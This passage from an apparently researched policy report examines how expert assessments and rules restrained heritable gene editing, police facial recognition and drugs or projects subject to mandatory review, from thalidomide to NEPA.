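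He Jiankui presented his data at the second international summit, in Hong Kong, days after news of the births broke. People who inherit two copies of a natural CCR5 variant that lacks 32 DNA letters strongly resist the most common kinds of HIV. Neither twin had this variant. In one girl, both copies of the gene had changes that nobody had studied. The other girl had one normal copy, so she could probably still catch HIV. There were also signs of mosaicism, the problem Huang's team had reported three years earlier.

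In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, fined him three million yuan (then about $430,000), and convicted two of his colleagues. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* recounts that the case also confirmed the birth of a third edited baby. Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer, told the magazine that some people regard the twins as evidence of safety because nobody has reported any problems. That evidence is weak because there are only two twins and outsiders know very little about their health.

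The academies responded by making their conditions more specific. In 2020 a commission of the two American academies and Britain's Royal Society said that nobody should attempt a pregnancy until scientists could make precise changes reliably, and that the first uses should be limited to serious single-gene diseases. According to Undark, the commission found it "difficult to envision" a test that could show, before implantation, that every cell had the right edit. At the third summit, in London in 2023, the organisers still found the evidence of safety insufficient.

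### What the law forbids

Scientists had no power to enforce any of this. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* identifies seven reports and position statements since 2015 as especially influential, and all seven were advisory.

Many countries had binding rules long before CRISPR. *Human Germline Interventions* (Hildt, 2016) cites the Council of Europe's 1997 Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only for medical purposes and only if the aim is not to alter the genome of descendants. The convention binds the countries that have ratified it. Britain and Germany have not, but both have their own restrictions.

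In 2015 the Center for Genetics and Society's *A Tipping Point on Human Germline Modification?* reported that more than 40 countries banned heritable editing. The center campaigns against such editing and gave only a round figure. In a more careful count in 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues examined policies in 106 countries and found that 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none expressly permitted it. Their count included guidelines as well as statutes, so it overstates how many countries could prosecute someone.

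The United States has no criminal ban on heritable embryo editing. But anyone who wants to test a new treatment on people there must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and for about ten years Congress has attached a clause to the agency's budget that blocks such applications for this research. FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* describes the version in the 2027 budget bill, which bars the FDA from spending money to receive an application for research that gives a human embryo a heritable change and prevents any such application from taking effect. The clause makes a lawful trial impossible, however good the evidence, because the FDA is not allowed to review it.

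A House committee added the clause to a bill in the summer of 2015, after the two appeals and Huang's paper but before the Washington summit. The timing suggests that the spring's alarm contributed, although opposition to embryo research in Congress was much older. Congress has to renew the clause every year. The House Appropriations Committee kept it in the agriculture spending bill for 2027, which the full House narrowly passed on 4 June 2026 (Heller, 2026, *House OKs Agriculture spending bill with 'modest' cuts*).

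The clause does not apply to laboratory research or to pregnancies abroad. Since the 1990s, a separate rule has barred federal money for most research that creates or destroys embryos, but scientists with private funds can still do this research. Patent holders also set limits. The Broad Institute, which licenses several of the main editing tools, told Undark that its written licences prohibit any use of the tools to modify the human germline.

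In 2018 China had guidelines against implanting edited embryos, but no law made it a specific crime, so prosecutors charged He Jiankui with illegal medical practice. Since March 2021 Chinese criminal law has explicitly prohibited implanting edited or cloned embryos, with up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. In 2024 the science ministry issued ethical guidelines that again ruled out clinical research on heritable editing.

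### The companies of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 three organisations, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine and two societies for cell and gene therapy, called for a ten-year international moratorium. Lanphier had chaired the Alliance when he wrote the 2015 appeal, and its members still had an interest in protecting non-heritable treatments from scandal. The three organisations estimated that research on the risks would take "much more than a decade".

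Startups, however, were already pursuing embryo editing. In June, Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) reported that a California company, Bootstrap Bio, was raising money to edit embryos. By August, the entrepreneur Cathy Tie had founded Manhattan Project, later called Manhattan Genomics, which NPR (2025) described as the first company to announce publicly that it would try to make gene-edited babies. Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, has invested in a third company, Preventive. In November, Palmgren's *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* (2025) noted that neither Manhattan Genomics nor Preventive had disclosed which diseases it would target.

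Two of the three soon closed. A Wired article that the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted in 2026 attributed the closures to money and internal conflict, so they are not evidence that the scientists' warnings worked. Tie then founded another company, Origin Genomics, which says it will operate only in the United States and follow its laws. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company was testing its technology on cells in New York to try to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

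Undark cites a Wall Street Journal report that Preventive, another company in the field, was also considering going abroad, to the United Arab Emirates. Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, told a 2025 conference in Berkeley that with enough money "you could probably get this done" in 12 to 24 months. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who later became an adviser to Preventive, thought the technology was three to five years from medical use. These forecasts and the three organisations' "decade" differ partly because they reflect different standards of proof, and nearly everyone who gave a timeline had a stake in the answer.

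Berry also argued that enhancement was the only real purpose of heritable editing, because embryo testing already handles almost all inherited disease. He has a point about how few cases testing leaves, but traits such as intelligence depend on many genes and on upbringing, and experts doubt that editing could change them much. If Berry is right that people would mainly want editing for enhancement, the committees that planned for a few families with serious diseases were preparing for the less likely use.

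The tools have improved since Huang's experiment. In base editing, scientists change single letters without cutting both strands of the DNA, which avoids much of the faulty repair. In June 2026, Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University reported using base editing on human embryos not intended for pregnancy (covered in The Irish Times, *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions*, 2026). The team altered sites linked to cholesterol and fetal haemoglobin, and found few small errors and no large deletions or missing chromosomes.

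But most of the edited embryos were still mosaics. The team thought that editing 5 to 12 hours after fertilisation might prevent this. The embryos also stopped developing if the team injected RNA instructions for making the editor instead of the ready-made protein. Egli and his colleagues wrote that medical use "remains premature". Huang's team had also used the word "premature" eleven years earlier.

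### Whom the warnings restrained

The warnings could only have delayed the first use slightly, if at all. He Jiankui had a team within about 14 months of Huang's paper, and the tool worked so badly that he could hardly have started much sooner.

The assessments seem to have had more effect on university scientists. Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American academic laboratories. She thought Egli's team might have broken it. If she is right, colleagues' disapproval held back even research that the 2015 summit had encouraged. But the lack of federal money would have kept most laboratories out of the field anyway, so the effect of disapproval is hard to isolate.

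The best evidence that a warning stopped a planned pregnancy comes from Russia. In 2019 the biologist Denis Rebrikov said publicly that he wanted to implant edited embryos. The health ministry replied that this was premature, in line with the World Health Organization's position, and Rebrikov said he would not proceed without official approval. The ministry gave the experts' judgement as its reason and, unlike Porteus or Mello, had the power to refuse. But this happened after the scandal over the twins, which had made governments more cautious.

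No one has confirmed the birth of another gene-edited baby since the third one in China. Two likely reasons are fear of prison and the small number of couples who need the technique. Forgoing it has held medicine back little so far, so restraint is easier here than with a weapon that generals believed they needed.

The present restraint also depends partly on technical doubt, as the 1949 advisers' case against the hydrogen bomb did. Most of the official statements say that heritable editing is not yet safe, and companies such as Origin Genomics are working to change that. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the American budget clause has "held a line" and allowed time to discuss whether the ban should be permanent. He added that scientists seem to be losing interest in that discussion.

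## Facial recognition and the findings on error and surveillance

Facial recognition software compares photographs of faces and estimates whether they show the same person. American police began using it in the early 2000s, and researchers soon found that it made more mistakes with some groups than with others. Companies, cities and police forces later restricted the technology, partly because of these findings, but many of the restrictions were narrow or did not last.

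When facial recognition software makes an error, it can lead police to stop or arrest the wrong person. When it works, police can use it to identify and track people who have done nothing wrong, such as everyone at a protest. Better accuracy reduces the harm from error but increases the harm from surveillance, because it makes tracking large numbers of people more practical. Most of the technical assessments measured only error. Many also came after police had started using the technology, so they could influence only its later spread.

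### Matching one face against millions

Facial recognition software performs one-to-one matching when it compares a new image with a single stored one, as a phone does to recognise its owner and unlock. A detective trying to identify a thief from a picture needs one-to-many matching, which compares the picture with every photograph in a database.

In both cases the software converts each face into a list of numbers and calculates a score for how similar two lists are. It reports a match if the score reaches a threshold chosen by the operator. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two images of the same person. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives.

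A tiny error rate can still produce many false positives in a large database. British police can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database and run about 25,000 face searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Suppose that the software wrongly matches two different people only once in a million comparisons. If f is that error rate and N is the number of photographs, then a search for someone who is not in the database returns at least one wrong candidate with probability

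1 − (1 − f)^N

| Photographs searched | Average number of wrong candidates | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a phone) | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 180,000 | 0.18 | 16% |
| 19 million | 19 | almost 100% |

At 25,000 searches a month, this would produce about 475,000 wrong candidates. The formula treats the comparisons as independent, which is only roughly true. Police can choose a threshold with a much lower error rate, but they then miss more of the people they are looking for.

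Some investigators use no threshold and ask for a fixed number of candidates, such as the 50 most similar faces. If the suspect is not in the database, all 50 are wrong. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) note in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that, in that case, differences in the algorithm's false positive rates no longer matter, and the result depends on the people who review the list.

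### What the tests found

In 2002 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other agencies tested ten companies' systems on visa photographs of 37,437 people. The best systems' identification rates were 6 to 9 percentage points higher for men than for women. These systems identified 74% of people aged 38 to 42 and 62% of those aged 18 to 22. The photographs all came from visa applications made in Mexico, so the test provided little evidence about differences by race.

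In *FR Demographics*, Klare, Klontz and Burge (2012) set out to confirm the biases that government tests had reported in 2002 and 2010, and to find out whether unbalanced training data caused them. In the full study, *Face Recognition Performance*, Klare, Burge and colleagues (2012) divided a large collection of photographs into eight groups by sex, race and age and tested six algorithms, three of them commercial. The commercial algorithms were consistently less accurate on women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30. Training an algorithm on a single racial or age group generally improved its results for that group, which suggested that developers could reduce the differences in accuracy.

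One of the commercial products was an early version of Cognitec's FaceVACS, the software that British police later used on their national database. Co-author Richard Vorder Bruegge worked for the FBI, which over the next few years opened its own face-search service to police across the country. At least one expert at the FBI therefore knew of the finding, but it had no visible effect on the bureau's plans.

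The same year, Phillips, O'Toole and colleagues showed in *Demographic Effects on Estimates of Automatic Face Recognition Performance* (2012) that measured accuracy also changes substantially with the race of the other people in the comparison. A company's accuracy figure may therefore not hold for a police database with a different population.

Unlike these studies, *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft, attracted a great deal of public attention. Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and used products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ to classify each face as male or female. The products misclassified between 21% and 35% of the darker-skinned women, but less than 1% of the lighter-skinned men.

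*Gender Shades* tested gender classification, which uses one photograph and does not identify anyone. Amazon raised this distinction in 2019, when Buolamwini and Deborah Raji reported that its product misclassified about 31% of darker-skinned women. Grother and colleagues later agreed that people had wrongly cited such results as evidence about face recognition. But they also found large differences between demographic groups in their own tests of face recognition, which NIST published in December 2019.

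*Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects* reports tests of 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were American mugshots, pictures from visa and immigration applications, and pictures taken at the border. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. With the application photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which is further evidence that the differences are not inevitable.

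Grother and colleagues also explained why earlier research could miss the problem. Most academic studies compared groups at the same false positive rate, which in effect gave each group its own threshold. Police use one threshold for everyone, so a group gets more false positives if the software rates its members' faces as more similar to one another.

One-to-many searches showed the same pattern less consistently. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) summarises a test on 1.6 million FBI mugshots in which many algorithms produced more false positives for African American women. The fairest algorithms were also among the most accurate, and a few showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

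Facial recognition has become much more accurate. In NIST's 2018 tests, the best algorithm failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches of a database of 26.6 million photographs, compared with 4% in 2014. Even the Cognitec software that the British government is now replacing put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). But those searches mostly used clear photographs of cooperative volunteers, and images from shop security cameras are often much worse.

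### The tools that Google and Facebook held back

Google and Facebook were worried about what face search could do if it worked. In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said the company had built the technology but withheld it because people could use it in very bad ways as well as good ones. He said it was the only technology he knew of that Google had built and then stopped for such a reason. Facebook engineers later built a prototype. The journalist Kashmir Hill describes an engineer who wore a hat with a phone strapped to it, and the phone spoke the names of the people he looked at. Facebook did not release the prototype either.

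This was restraint, since both companies had a working tool and many potential users. It is less clear how much of that restraint came from their assessment of the danger. Neither company needed the product to make money, and an app that identified strangers would have brought lawsuits, particularly in Illinois, whose biometric privacy law cost Facebook $650 million over a milder feature that suggested names for people in photographs.

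Their restraint lasted for years but did not keep the tool from the police. Hoan Ton-That, a programmer, and Richard Schwartz, a former aide to a New York mayor, founded the company now called Clearview AI in 2017. Ton-That used published research and free software to build the tool, and the company copied photographs from Facebook, YouTube and millions of other sites without asking. The Indiana State Police tried the product in early 2019 and identified a gunman within 20 minutes. By January 2020, when Hill revealed the company's work in The New York Times, Clearview had about three billion images and said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had used its product in the previous year.

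Withholding the tool therefore gave the companies and Congress some time, but neither used it to set rules that would bind a newcomer. AI developers later faced the same difficulty when they withheld chatbots. The later limits on Clearview came from courts and regulators. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit by agreeing not to sell its database to most private businesses in the United States, and European regulators have fined it tens of millions of euros. Police in most states could still buy the database, and by 2023 the company said it held 30 billion images.

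### The sales limits of 2020

In June 2020 three large companies limited what they sold to the police. IBM announced on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its face-matching product, Rekognition. On 11 June Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it.

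The order of events suggests that protest was the immediate cause. Amazon spent much of 2019 disputing the research, even after dozens of AI researchers had asked it to stop selling to police. NIST's report came out in December 2019, and none of the three companies announced such a limit in the next five months. A police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd on 25 May 2020, and all three companies announced limits within three weeks. The studies probably still mattered, because they gave the companies a specific technical reason to single out this product.

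Microsoft's refusal of a sale is somewhat better evidence that a technical finding changed a decision. In April 2019 its president, Brad Smith, said the company had refused to supply facial recognition software to a Californian police agency that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers stopped. Microsoft had concluded that the software would lead officers to hold innocent women and minorities too often, because it had been trained mostly on images of white men. This is the company's own account, but Microsoft refused before the protests and lost a customer by doing so.

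Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft also kept its restriction and in 2024 explicitly barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. IBM's commitment was narrower than it sounded. In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that it had signed a £54.7 million contract to build a biometric platform for the British Home Office that would include face matching. IBM said this was not a general-purpose product.

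The three companies' decisions did little to reduce police use, because most departments already bought the software from specialists such as NEC, Idemia, Cognitec and Clearview. A company's refusal to supply a technology restrains the buyer only if other suppliers also refuse.

### Wrongful arrests

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A facial recognition search using a blurry still from the shop's security video had returned his old driving licence photograph. Detectives had then shown the photograph in a line-up to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on the video, and she had picked Williams. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

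Later that year Detroit's police chief, James Craig, said the software would misidentify people 95 to 97% of the time if officers relied on it alone. His department's policy already treated a match as a lead that officers had to confirm, but the line-up was a poor way to confirm it. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so a person comparing the same two faces was likely to see the resemblance too.

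The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in the United States by January 2025, and nearly all of those arrested were Black. This fits the findings on false positives, but eight known cases cannot show how much of the disparity came from the software and how much from the way police used it. Better software would have prevented some of the arrests, but not those in which the real offender was missing from the database, because the most similar face would still have belonged to someone else.

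Williams sued, and in June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules. Officers may no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face search or on a line-up that followed directly from one. They must first find independent evidence linking the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train its officers and review past cases, and a court can enforce the agreement for four years.

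These conditions address how the mistake happened better than an accuracy standard would. But Detroit accepted them after three people had sued over wrongful arrests. By then, eight years had passed since Georgetown University researchers described the dangers of police face searches, and five since NIST's report. The arrests and lawsuits, rather than the assessments, seem to have led to the conditions.

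### Bans, repeals and the European rules

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police from using facial recognition. More than a dozen other places followed, including Boston, Portland and Minneapolis. Their councils cited the error studies and the threat to civil liberties.

Some governments soon loosened their bans. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020, then allowed it again for investigating violent crimes in July 2022, after a rise in killings. Virginia in effect barred its local police from using it in 2021, then replaced the ban the next year with conditions, including a requirement that the software score at least 98% accuracy in a NIST test, with little variation between groups. This requirement applied the technical findings directly, but an objection based on error no longer holds once a product passes the test, and police can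 then buy it.

San Francisco's ban lasted longer, but The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers there and in Austin had got around their cities' bans by asking neighbouring agencies to run searches for them.

The European Union's AI Act, whose prohibitions took effect in February 2025, is aimed more at surveillance. It bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent a terrorist attack or other serious threat to life, or locate suspects in serious crimes. Even then, a national law must permit the use, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve it in advance. The Act also bans building face databases by copying images indiscriminately from the internet, as Clearview did. It still allows searches of recorded images, like the one that led to Williams's arrest, under separate conditions.

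### The British police database

Police in Britain changed how they used facial recognition because of a test, then soon reversed the change. Documents record the reasons for both decisions.

Facial recognition has been part of the Police National Database since about 2013. The Home Office upgraded the software in 2021. Its tests in 2022 found seven times as many correct matches but more false positives for women than for men. In late 2023 it commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to study the bias.

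The laboratory reused photographs of 401 volunteers from a 2022 test of a different algorithm, and searched for them among about 180,000 police photographs, divided evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in this database and 3,914 for people who were not. The results depended heavily on the threshold:

| Match threshold | Searches that found the right person | Wrong candidate, all groups | Wrong candidate, Black women | Wrong candidate, white women |
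|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman who was not in the database was almost 100 times as likely to return a wrong candidate as a search for a white woman. That ratio is imprecise because the test included only 60 Black women and the rate for white women was close to zero. However, the difference between Black and white people was far too large to be due to chance. Raising the threshold to 0.85 removed most of the false positives and lowered the rate of correct matches by less than two percentage points.

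Innocent people whom the software suggests as matches face greater risk than the person in the search image. The laboratory calculated the race and sex of these wrong candidates, assuming that the people searched for had the same demographic mix as the people arrested. Black women made up about 1% of those arrested but 9% of the wrong candidates at a threshold of 0.70. White men made up 69% of those arrested and 29% of the wrong candidates.

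Wilding and Boffey, citing internal documents, report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, raised the threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer investigative leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

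At 25,000 searches a month, the lower threshold gives police possible matches in roughly 10,500 more cases. Nobody has published how many of those matches were correct. If 14% of searches concerned people in the database and the software found them all at either threshold, every additional match was wrong. But street cameras often produce poor images, in which even the right person can score low, so the higher threshold may also have made police miss real suspects. The council could have checked a sample of the matches that the higher threshold excluded before deciding, but no such check appears in the published accounts.

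Wilding and Boffey report that the Home Office and the council refused to reveal the current threshold. According to the Home Office's summary, the software found the right person in more than 99% of the test searches at the setting police use. The laboratory's figures imply that this threshold is about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. That is hard to reconcile with the summary's description of the problem as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances".

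The organisations that wanted the leads decided to reverse the change while the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law and might have objected, did not know about the bias. The Home Office published the test on 4 December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs had learned of the bias. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner said the ICO had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police.

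The Home Office's main defence is that a trained operator and an investigator check every possible match and look for other evidence. According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. But the documents do not show how many people police questioned by mistake. Detroit's police also required officers to confirm a match.

The Home Office's lasting response was to buy a different algorithm, which it says has no significant bias at suitable settings. In December 2025 it planned to test the algorithm in operation early the next year, and Wilding and Boffey reported that the department expected to start using it in 2026. On 4 November 2026 the Home Office said in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* that the algorithm would not be available until 2027. By then more than two years had passed since the first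 warning, and the higher threshold had lasted about a month.

Essex Police responded differently to a similar concern. It paused its use of live facial recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Live recognition was an additional tool that Essex could suspend on its own, whereas forces across the country relied on the national database.

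### When the match is correct

Live facial recognition scans the faces of everyone who walks past a camera and compares them with a watchlist. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the Metropolitan Police tested fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. The force reported 173 arrests, including people wanted for rape and kidnap, and a 10.5% fall in crime in the area compared with the year before. It said that only one of the almost half a million people scanned was wrongly identified, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, notes that the police had not released the full evaluation.

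If the figure is right, the cameras in Croydon made very few errors. The pilot still scanned more than 2,500 people for each arrest, and almost none of them were suspects. Testing for false positives cannot show whether that is acceptable, because the cameras were working as intended when they scanned those people.

Greater accuracy has come with much wider use. By late September 2025, police in England and Wales had scanned 13.3 million faces since 2015, and 76% of the deployments took place in 2024 and 2025 (Jacques, 2025, *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*). By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces were using live facial recognition, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. Forces were also adopting phone apps for identity checks in the street, and at least one had discussed using drones to identify people at protests (Wilding and Dathan, 2026,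 *Police expand use of facial recognition apps*).

Immigration officers in the United States already use such an app on a large scale. In June 2025, 404 Media revealed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had an app called Mobile Fortify that lets an officer point a phone at someone and search government databases of about 200 million images. According to a government document, people could not refuse a scan, and the department would keep the photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens. Illinois and Chicago said in a lawsuit that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times by January 2026.

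The app can cause harm through both error and surveillance. 404 Media reported that it gave two different wrong names for one woman whom officers had detained. Because the app searches 200 million images, it needs an error rate about ten times lower than a search of the British database would to produce the same number of wrong candidates. Yet a member of Congress said ICE officials had told him they could trust a match over a birth certificate. If the app made no mistakes, officers could identify anyone they met in the street, including people watching or protesting against a raid.

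Wired found in January 2026 that a government inventory listed the app as in use while ICE's assessment of its impact was still incomplete. Federal guidance called for agencies to finish such assessments before using a technology.

Some opponents have always objected to accurate systems too. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, restates the Electronic Frontier Foundation's view that the technology is too dangerous for police "whether it is fully accurate or not". This position is harder to support with measurements, and its defenders have to account for the Croydon arrests, which included suspects in very serious crimes. But their objection does not depend on a defect that a company can fix. Campaigners who emphasised error had a clearer case in 2019, and the police now respond to it by buying better software.

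The British government's plans of November 2026 would do more about error than about surveillance. The law would require independent testing for bias, and a new watchdog could ask a court to stop a police force that broke the rules. Forces could use facial recognition only where officers believed wanted people might be present, which is nearly always plausible in a busy town centre. The government is also spending £11 million to triple the number of vans with live recognition cameras.

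William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of these technologies. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the government's plans but said that live facial recognition conflicts directly with the rights to privacy and peaceful assembly, and that the government had not yet explained who would decide whether a particular use was acceptable.

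## Drug approval, environmental review and pathogen research: assessment required by rule

Some rules require an assessment of every project of a certain kind, such as a new drug, a dam or an experiment on a dangerous virus. Because the rules cover little-known projects as well as famous ones, researchers can count the outcomes, which differ widely between fields. Between 2000 and 2012, the FDA turned down half of the new drugs it considered on first review. Environmental reviews seldom stop a project but often alter it. In about five years, American officials sent only three pathogen projects to the committee responsible for reviewing the most dangerous work.

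### Thalidomide

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already available in dozens of countries. The application looked "very easy" to approve, according to WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024). The FDA assigned it to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had just joined the agency.

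A 1938 law required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before they sold it, but the drug could go on sale if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Seven full-time and four part-time employees reviewed all such applications, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, restarted the 60-day period by telling the manufacturer Merrell that its application was incomplete.

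Merrell had relied on testimonials, but Kelsey wanted clinical data. According to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, her husband, an NIH pharmacologist, read parts of the file for her. He singled out the claim that thalidomide had no lethal dose, a claim he thought nobody could make about any other substance.

At first Kelsey thought only that Merrell had failed to prove thalidomide safe, not that it was unsafe. She was not looking for birth defects. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* adds that she had no idea what was happening in Europe, and according to Global Health NOW, nobody had studied the drug's use against morning sickness. In February 1961 she read a letter in the British Medical Journal about nerve damage in the hands and feet of long-term users. She asked Merrell for more information, and that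 spring she also asked about safety in pregnancy. The company complained to her superiors and called her objections "slightly libelous", according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*.

In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide after doctors linked it to severe limb deformities in newborns. Merrell gave up its application the following March. The drug had harmed thousands of children abroad and about 17 in the United States. Kelsey could block sales there, but the law barely regulated trials, so Merrell had been able to give doctors some 2.5 million tablets for experimental use.

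The evidence that Kelsey's review changed the outcome is unusually good, because other countries allowed the same drug and it harmed people there. She did not foresee that harm, but she didn't need to, because Merrell had the burden of proof and she could refuse approval as long as its evidence did not convince her. Frisch and Peierls, Franck and the 1949 advisers, by contrast, had to persuade a government to hold back.

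She also had some luck with timing. Doctors discovered the birth defects about 14 months after Merrell applied. If the discovery had taken five years, the company might have produced respectable studies of adults by then, and she would have had little reason to refuse approval.

The scandal revived a stalled reform bill, and Congress passed it in October 1962. Under the new law, the FDA had to approve a drug before it could go on sale; previously, a drug could be sold if the agency missed a deadline. Manufacturers also had to show from well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and researchers generally needed patients' consent to test drugs on them. The requirement to show effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative, but failure to meet it later became a major reason for refusing drugs.

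### How many drugs fail

*Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks et al., 2014) covers applications for therapeutic drugs whose active ingredients had never been sold in the United States. It includes every such application that companies first submitted between October 2000 and September 2012, except the few they withdrew before a decision, and follows them until June 2013.

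| Outcome | Drugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved at the first attempt | 151 | 50% |
| Approved after one or more further attempts | 71 | 23.5% |
| Not approved by June 2013 | 80 | 26.5% |

Concerns about safety were about equally common among the drugs that eventually succeeded (52%) and those that did not (54%). Doubts about effectiveness were much less common among the drugs that succeeded (39%) than among those that did not (76%). In the trials of 11 drugs that failed at first, more patients died on the new drug than on the one it was compared with, and the FDA approved none of the 11 during the study.

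Sacks and colleagues stress that many drugs failed to win approval at first because the FDA could not tell from the application whether they were safe and effective. Kelsey had raised the same objection. But the 71 drugs that were approved later took a median of 435 extra days, during which patients who could have benefited went without them.

These figures are now old. In a later sample, which ended around the start of 2018, the FDA refused to begin reviewing 73 of 1,180 new drug applications, or 6.2%, according to *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*. *New drug submissions in Canada* reports that Canada's regulator approved 257 of the 272 new drugs it considered from December 2015 to the end of 2022. This high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that Canada's regulator is more lenient than the FDA, because companies often apply in Canada with drugs that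 have already passed an American or European review.

### A duty to study harm

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires American agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action before they take it, but not to avoid those effects. Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues (2004), in *The interminable issue of effectiveness*, note that courts have treated NEPA as a procedural law. An agency that accurately describes how a road will destroy a wetland has complied with NEPA and may build the road unless another law forbids it.

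The agency that wants to build or permit a project is usually also responsible for assessing it. Opponents can challenge the assessment in court, as the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* explains, but they have to show that the agency failed to follow the required steps. If they win, the agency can correct the assessment and reach the same decision.

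Few actions receive a full study, called an environmental impact statement. Ruple, Pleune and Heiny, in *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation*, put the share at 1% of roughly 50,000 decisions a year. Zapatka and Landau (2026), in *NEPA by the Numbers*, found that agencies handled 91% of about 32,000 energy project reviews as categorical exclusions. A categorical exclusion is the lightest form of review, takes days or weeks, and is for types of action that normally do little damage. Larger solar projects were more likely to get a more detailed review, so the sorting seems broadly sensible.

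Several studies have tried to measure what the fuller reviews achieve. Cashmore and colleagues collected mostly European surveys, including one of 40 British planning decisions and one of 100 Dutch projects. *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025) examined 108 American impact statements to find out what agencies had changed and whether they credited public comments for the changes. Resources for the Future's *How Long Does It Take?* followed solar and wind projects through review. In Australia, where the environment minister can refuse a project, the Australia Institute's *Key administration statistics* counted refusals from 2000 to about 2015.

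| Sample | Stopped | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 British planning decisions | One decision would have been different without the review | About two-thirds of projects |
| 100 Dutch projects | Not measured | Design changes in 52% |
| 108 American impact statements | Not measured | New or altered options in 64%, new measures to limit harm in 42% |
| 32 American solar projects | Not measured | Four redesigned and made smaller |
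| About 1,500 Australian projects that needed full assessment | 12 refused | Conditions on nearly all approvals |

Where these reviews have an effect, they mostly modify projects. In the British study, planning officers thought that 47% of the reviews had made no difference to the decision. They thought another half had not changed the decision but had supplied useful information or helped them set conditions. Cashmore and colleagues describe the usual result as "fine tuning", which rarely affects basic questions such as where to build.

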